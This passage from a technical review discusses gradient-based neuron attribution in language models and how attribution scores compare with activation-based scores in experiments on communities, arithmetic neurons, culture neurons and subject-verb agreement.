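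Keeping only positive scores is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be a mistake in a search for every neuron that influences an answer, including those that suppress it. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) takes the absolute value of the score instead, which suits pruning because deleting a neuron can matter whether the output goes up or down. Kramár and colleagues also take absolute values before averaging over pairs of inputs, so that opposite effects don't cancel.

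Even with a positive cutoff, a gradient score can find neurons that have negative values. For example, Arora and colleagues identified neuron 8079 in layer 23, whose gated product is negative when the model is about to name a capital. They multiplied the neuron's value by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of them, changing this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

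This shows that a negative product can matter a great deal, but it isn't evidence about negative gates, because the gate may have been positive and the up value negative. In that case, a count of positive gate activations would have included this neuron.

### Redundant neurons

Gradients and single ablations both miss neurons that can substitute for each other. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje give an example with two inputs, $i_1$ and $i_2$, and an output that equals their sum up to a maximum of 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1. The gradient is zero because a small change in either input has no effect. Yet setting both inputs to zero reduces the output to 0.

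Integrated gradients can handle this case if both inputs rise from 0 to 1 together. The output then increases over the first half of the path and is flat over the second half, and each input gets a score of 0.5. If only one input rises while the other stays at 1, the rising input gets a score of zero. Because the result depends on the path, computing integrated gradients for one neuron at a time doesn't solve the problem.

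Moving values together doesn't always divide the credit in an obvious way. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and baselines of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the smaller input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could move from their baselines, gives each input 0.5. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

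Redundancy also occurs in trained transformers. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer models to sort numbers and looked for components with large gradients but little effect when ablated alone. Ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of them in a model lowered it by 43.8 points.

Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual ablations predict. But that prediction is the average effect of ablating one component, and adding up the effects of all the components in a set would give a larger one. The score was also the size of the gradient with respect to the weights, not activation times gradient. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the limits of single ablations than about attribution scores for neurons. Components with high gradient scores mattered as a group,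 even though removing any one of them did little.

In larger models, other parts can compensate when one part changes, which researchers call self-repair. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) finds self-repair among attention scores in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Its corrected backward pass gives higher attributions to the attention scores with the strongest self-repair. This correction is for attention, so it wouldn't by itself reveal redundant feed-forward neurons.

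### Curved responses and cancelling effects

First-order scores can also be wrong for a neuron without substitutes, because later layers respond to it nonlinearly. Suppose the output is $z^2$ and $z$ is 3. The derivative is 6, so activation times gradient gives 18, but setting $z$ to zero lowers the output by only 9. Measuring at $z$ removes the error from the neuron's own gate but not the error from later layers.

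Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that later layers are the main source of error in attribution patching. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response differed from the curvature of the neuron's activation function by a factor of 2 to 66. The two curvatures had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the scores with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors of more than 750%, larger than those of the uncorrected scores.

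Their solution adds the second-order term of the approximation. With a zero baseline, the corrected estimate is:

$$M(n) - M(0) \approx n\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial n} - \frac{1}{2}n^2\,\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial n^2}$$

In the example, the second derivative is 2, so the correction is 9 and the estimate becomes $18 - 9 = 9$, which is exact. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original score gives a measure of the score's reliability. Here the ratio is 0.5, so the original score could be off by about half. When the ratio is near 1, the correction is about as large as the score and could reverse its sign.

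The correction requires a second backward pass and takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. It can overshoot when the neuron is far from its baseline, in which case Zhang and Wang divide the distance into several steps and correct at each one. They suggest computing the uncorrected score for every component and correcting only those with a poor reliability measure, although that measure itself requires the second-order term.

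Curvature may be a minor problem for most individual neurons. In their work on neuron gradients, Zhao and colleagues found that at least 92% of the neurons they sampled in six of the seven models had a nearly linear effect for shifts of up to 2 in either direction, compared with 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. The linear relationship weakened with larger shifts and when they changed many neurons at once. A score that predicts one neuron's effect well can therefore poorly predict the effect of ablating a thousand neurons together.

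Small errors in a gradient estimate can also matter when a neuron has two opposing effects. Kramár and colleagues distinguish a neuron's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total falls to 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

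GradDrop is a method for finding neurons whose direct and indirect effects cancel. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and recomputes the scores, which takes one backward pass per layer. When it blocks a layer that carries the indirect effect, the two effects no longer cancel. It then averages the absolute scores over all the layers. The average has no sign and no longer estimates the neuron's total effect, but it makes a neuron with large opposing effects harder to overlook.

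Kramár and colleagues use the scores to decide which neurons to test first. They start with the highest absolute score and measure each neuron's real effect by patching. This catches scores that are too high, but the tests may never reach neurons whose scores are too low. So they also patch random groups of the remaining neurons to estimate how large an effect the scores could have missed. Redundant neurons with low scores would show up in this test only if a group happened to include enough of them.

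## Gradient scores and activation scores compared in experiments

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with eight scores and ran the same causal tests on every selection. The five scores that included a gradient did far better than the three that used only activations.

### Eight scores on one model

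The researchers were looking for communities, which are small groups of neurons that a model uses together on many prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. At the last token of each prompt, score every neuron and keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Link any two neurons that appear in these lists together more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the linked neurons into communities of 2 to 128 neurons.
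4. Test each community by setting neurons to zero and measuring the KL divergence, which is how far the next-token probabilities move from the original ones.

A community explains a prompt if three conditions hold in the same set of layers:

- Removing the community changes the prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7).
- Removing all the feed-forward neurons in those layers also changes it substantially.
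- Removing all of them except the community leaves the prediction nearly unchanged (at most 0.2).

When the researchers removed whole layers or everything outside a community, they kept a few "always-on" neurons that score highly on more than a fifth of prompts.

One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing these six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053.

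Coverage is the share of prompts that at least one community explains. A prompt counts as covered even if it is explained in only one layer, so in a covered prompt a few neurons account for part of the computation. The table gives the coverage for each score on the same 852,263 prompts.

| Score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient, for the model's most likely next token | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times gradient | 9.04% |
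| Activation times gradient, for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation times gradient, for the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation times length of the output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities (baseline) | 2.91% |

All eight scores used absolute values, so the activation-only scores kept large negative activations that a count of positive activations would discard. They still did badly. They did not measure sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the neuron's value changed. Including negative activations is not enough to make an activation score a good measure of a neuron's importance.

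This argument depends a little on where the researchers measured the neurons. Their term, "post-nonlinearity activation", could mean the gate activation or the gated product. Negative gate activations are never larger than 0.28 in size, so they would rarely reach the top five in a layer even if their sign were ignored. If the researchers measured gate activations, the standardised score is a better test, because it measures how far a value is from the neuron's own average. A value of −0.2 can be very unusual for a neuron that is normally at 0.7. The standardised score did no better than the others.

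Combining activation size with the gradient raises coverage from 6.31% to 9.94%. The gradient alone gives high scores to neurons whose changes would affect the output, even if their current values are close to zero and removing them would barely change it.

Weighting the activation by the length of the output vector hardly helped. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) prefers this score to gradients because it needs no target answer, avoids noisy gradients and allows comparison across languages and datasets. These are practical advantages, but the score measures only how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, and later layers may not respond to what it adds.

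The activation-only scores also did slightly worse than the shuffled baseline, but this doesn't show that they are worse than chance. Shilov and colleagues built the baseline by taking successful communities from the best gradient score and exchanging their neurons within each layer, so the shuffled groups consist of neurons that the gradient score had already chosen. Groups of randomly chosen neurons might have done much worse.

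A more serious objection is that the causal tests measure something close to what the winning score estimates. Activation times gradient approximates how setting a neuron to zero affects the probability of the top token, and the tests set neurons to zero and measure the change in the probabilities. The activation scores don't estimate this effect. The result isn't circular, because the tests remove whole groups of neurons and check that the rest of the layer is dispensable, which a single-neuron score doesn't estimate. But the tests still favour scores designed to predict ablation effects.

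The comparison is therefore good evidence about contribution (what a neuron does to the output) but provides little evidence about selectivity (which inputs a neuron responds to). LAPE and ConAct measure selectivity by comparing activation rates across categories, whereas the activation scores here ranked neurons by activation size on one prompt at a time. A neuron with large activations on every text would rank highly here, but LAPE would reject it.

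Even the best score left most prompts unexplained. Using ten million prompts to find communities raised coverage to only 10.3%, and coverage was 3.3% when one community had to pass the tests in at least twelve layers. The researchers say the other prompts may depend on larger groups of neurons or on communities that their method missed.

The "an" community also shows why single-neuron ablation is a poor way to check these selections. On 100 prompts, the researchers kept only the community and the always-on neurons in its six layers, then removed members of the community. Removing any one left the average KL divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. The gradient score could still find these interchangeable neurons because each one only had to rank in the top five of its own layer. By contrast, removing one neuron from a community that copies names from earlier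 in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Recovering known arithmetic neurons

Shilov and colleagues also checked activation-times-gradient scores against 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found without them. These neurons, in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, perform addition, both in sums and in questions about hours, months and weekdays. To find them, Feucht and colleagues first learned which directions in the model's internal state carry the relevant numbers, then selected neurons whose output vectors point along those directions.

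For each type of question, Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's 14,336 neurons by their average score on 256 prompts and looked at the top 40.

| Question type | Known neurons in the top 40 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17 of 28 | 61% |
| Hours | 20 of 26 | 77% |
| Months | 13 of 16 | 81% |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 | 93% |

For addition, 17 of the top 40 neurons by gradient score were on the known list, while a random 40 would include fewer than 0.1 on average. This supports the gradient score without relying on zero ablation, so the objection about circular tests is weaker here. However, the check didn't include activation-only scores, which might also find arithmetic neurons if those neurons have large activations on arithmetic questions. The other 23 neurons may be false positives or neurons that Feucht and colleagues missed.

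Activation times gradient recovers single arithmetic neurons well, but it does much worse on arithmetic when used to select larger components. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses it to choose whole attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, then measures how much of the model's performance the chosen parts preserve, averaged over selections of different sizes. On subject-verb agreement, it scored 1.10 to 1.26, almost the same as integrated gradients. On four arithmetic tasks, it scored only 0.14, while integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20. Removing a whole layer changes the model much more than removing one neuron, so a straight-line estimate of the effect can be less accurate.

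### Culture neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues used activation times gradient to find neurons that help models answer questions about everyday life in different countries. Their questions came from BLEnD, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 16 countries. They selected neurons using questions about food, work and sport, then tested them on questions about education, family and holidays.

A gradient score finds any neuron that helps produce the right answer, including neurons that handle the answer format. The researchers therefore used two control datasets:

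- **Questions with the question removed**, leaving only the instructions and the answer choices. They subtracted each neuron's score on these from its score on the full questions.
- **Reading exercises whose answer is a country name in the passage.** They discarded the 1% of neurons with the highest scores on these, because such neurons may only recognise or copy country names.

The remaining "culture-general" neurons made up less than 1% of the total. The researchers also counted values inside attention layers as neurons, but most of the selected neurons were in feed-forward layers. The table shows percentage accuracy for three of the six models. Guessing would score 25% on BLEnD and 20% on CommonsenseQA, a test of general common sense.

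| Model | Test | No masking | Culture neurons masked | Random neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | BLEnD | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | CommonsenseQA | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | BLEnD | 66.0 | 35.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | CommonsenseQA | 81.8 | 75.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLEnD | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |

Gemma lost two thirds of its margin over guessing on BLEnD and much less on common sense. Qwen lost 30 points on BLEnD, the largest drop in any model. The damage to Llama was much less specific to culture. It lost nearly 25 points on CommonsenseQA, while the other five models lost between 1.6 and 9.8.

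The control datasets were essential for specificity. When the researchers left out the reading exercises, masking the selected neurons reduced Llama's accuracy on similar exercises from 100% to zero. With the control, accuracy after masking was 96%. Without the subtraction, Gemma's BLEnD score was about the same, at 39.7%, but its CommonsenseQA score fell to 70.1%. A high gradient score is evidence that a neuron contributes to an answer, but researchers need controls to find out what kind of contribution it makes.

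Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to one country by comparing each neuron's gradient score for that country with its scores for the others. This measures how selectively a neuron contributes, rather than how selectively it activates. Masking the neurons for Mexico usually harmed performance most on questions about Mexico, followed by questions about Spain. But the top neuron for Iran in Gemma had a positive score on only 38% of the Iranian questions analysed, so it probably helps with particular facts rather than with Iranian culture as a whole.

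As a comparison with activation counting, they repeated LAPE and Namazifard and Galke's culture method in Gemma. Masking those neurons hardly changed accuracy on the cultural benchmarks. This favours the gradient method, but the comparison has several problems:

- **The sets differed in size.** The activation method found only 264 "pure" Persian neurons, while the gradient method found 2,948 for Iran. The Chinese sets were similar, with 2,462 and 2,667 neurons.
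- **The data differed.** The gradient method used questions in the same format as the main test, while the activation methods used ordinary texts in several languages.
- **All the test questions were in English.** Neurons for processing Danish or Persian would have little effect on them, however well LAPE had chosen them.

ConAct also counts positive activations, but on correctly answered questions about culture, and ablating the neurons it selects did lower accuracy for the target culture. This suggests that the data may matter a lot. A fair test of the scores would compute activation rates and gradient scores on the same BLEnD questions, with the same controls and the same number of selected neurons.

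Some gradient scores did not work. Yamamoto and colleagues normally took a neuron's highest score over all tokens in a question. When they took the average instead, masking the selected neurons left Gemma at 59.5% on BLEnD, close to the 63.6% for random neurons. Another version multiplied a neuron's input weights by the gradient with respect to those weights, and Gemma scored 56.5% after masking.

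These two failures are probably not independent. If $x_i$ is the input at token $i$ and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer, the weight-based score for a gate neuron is:

$$w \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial w} = \sum_i (w \cdot x_i)\frac{\partial P}{\partial g_i} = \sum_i g_i \frac{\partial P}{\partial g_i}$$

This is pre-activation times gradient, summed over the tokens. If the researchers also computed their usual score at the pre-activation, as their description suggests, the average is this sum divided by the number of tokens. In theory, the sum should predict the effect of masking a neuron at every token better than the maximum does. It may have failed because it adds up the errors of the linear approximation at every token. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest instead that tokens without cultural content obscure the signal.

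### Neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues asked how few neurons a model needs to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". For each of four sentence patterns, they selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of sentences and tested on 40 others. Their measure $m$ was the difference between the model's raw scores for the correct and incorrect verbs.

To test a selected set $C$, they replaced everything outside it with average values and computed its faithfulness:

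$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the result for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when every candidate neuron is set to its average. If these are 4.0 and 0.5, and the selected set alone gives 3.8, faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. The researchers also ablated the selected set, which should remove nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

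With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, where the same neuron at two token positions counts as two. RelP needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients for the same performance, although it used one backward pass and integrated gradients used ten. It also did better when the researchers selected neurons with a zero baseline instead of contrasting sentences.

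The choice of what to measure mattered even more. Measuring gated products gave sets about 100 times smaller than measuring individual coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output. Each coordinate mixes contributions from thousands of neurons, so a small set of coordinates can't isolate a few neurons.

This experiment compares gradient methods only with each other, not with an activation score, but it does show that negative products matter for agreement. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 had the highest score at the subject when a phrase such as "near the cars" separated the subject from the verb. Its product is negative on English plural subjects such as "they", so counting only positive products would treat it as inactive on those words. As with the state-capital neuron, this isn't evidence about negative gates.

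RelP's advantage is less clear on larger components, which Arora and colleagues also tested with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has five tasks. RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as for ordinary attribution patching and slightly lower than the 0.10 of the best version of integrated gradients.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares RelP with a version of integrated gradients at the level of neurons and finds neither consistently better. Under zero ablation, the neurons they selected were about equally necessary for their tasks, with scores of 0.50 and 0.49 respectively. Under mean ablation, the scores were 0.45 and 0.49. The neurons selected by integrated gradients were somewhat more task-specific under both kinds of ablation.

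### How far attribution methods agree

Yao and colleagues tested whether different attribution methods identify the same neurons for subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B. They compared RelP with integrated gradients, a zero baseline with a contrasting one, and the total effect with the direct effect, which leaves out paths through later feed-forward layers.

| Comparison | Shared among the top 50 | Shared among the top 1,024 |
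|---|---|---|
| RelP and integrated gradients | 44 | not reported |
| Zero and contrasting baselines | 50 | 944 |
| Direct and total effects | 42 | 356 |

The methods agree well on the most important neurons. Further down the ranking, direct and total effects differ greatly, because many neurons affect the output mainly through later neurons. Any of these methods can therefore find a few top neurons, but a list of a thousand depends heavily on the choice of method.

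The baselines agree closely partly because of the experiment's design. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a plural subject and 1 on a singular one, and raising it by 1 increases the preference for the plural verb by 0.5 in both cases. The derivative of the preference for the correct verb is then 0.5 for plural subjects and −0.5 for singular subjects. With a zero baseline, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which average 0.5. With the other sentence as the baseline, both scores are 1, so the average is twice as large.

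If every neuron behaved this way, the two baselines would give the same ranking. The dataset contains equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, so the part of the activation common to both cancels. On ordinary text without such balanced pairs, the choice of baseline could matter much more.

Agreement between methods also doesn't show that they are right, since RelP and integrated gradients both rely on gradients and could make the same mistakes. Interventions provide better evidence. Yao and colleagues built a final set of 18 neurons and one attention head, partly by hand. Replacing these with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. All 18 neurons were in the top 35 under both methods.

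Grammar may be an unusually favourable case. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) splits a dataset in two and compares the importance rankings from each half, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On reasoning tasks, the correlation was 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. When the real effect of one neuron is so small, a more accurate gradient can't produce a reliable ranking, and researchers have to score groups instead.

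### Selectivity and contribution

An attribution score with a contrasting baseline measures both selectivity and contribution. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* explains that in attribution patching, the difference in activation between two inputs shows how strongly a neuron responds to the contrast, and the gradient shows how much the output depends on the neuron. The table gives three illustrative neurons, with French text and its English translation as the two inputs.

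| Activation on French | Activation on English | Gradient on French | Zero-baseline score | Contrasting-baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.7 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The top-row neuron is selective for French but doesn't affect the output. The middle-row neuron contributes to the prediction but behaves the same way on English text, so only the zero-baseline score identifies it. This is why Yamamoto and colleagues, who used a zero baseline, needed control datasets. The bottom-row neuron is both selective and important, although a count of positive activations would record it as inactive on French.

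*CRANE* (2026) applies the same distinction to language neurons, selecting them by their relevance to the output instead of their activation. It finds that neurons can matter most for one language and still contribute to others.

Selectivity still gives some information about contribution. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studies neurons that distinguish between two meanings of the same word, such as "match". In models with up to 345 million parameters, replacing these neurons' activations with their averages changed predictions three to five times as much as doing the same to matched groups of other neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

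Selectivity was more useful for predicting which sentences the damage would affect. In GPT-2, ablating the neurons selective for one meaning of a word raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences that used that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences that used the other. Ablating the same number of unselective neurons changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17, respectively.
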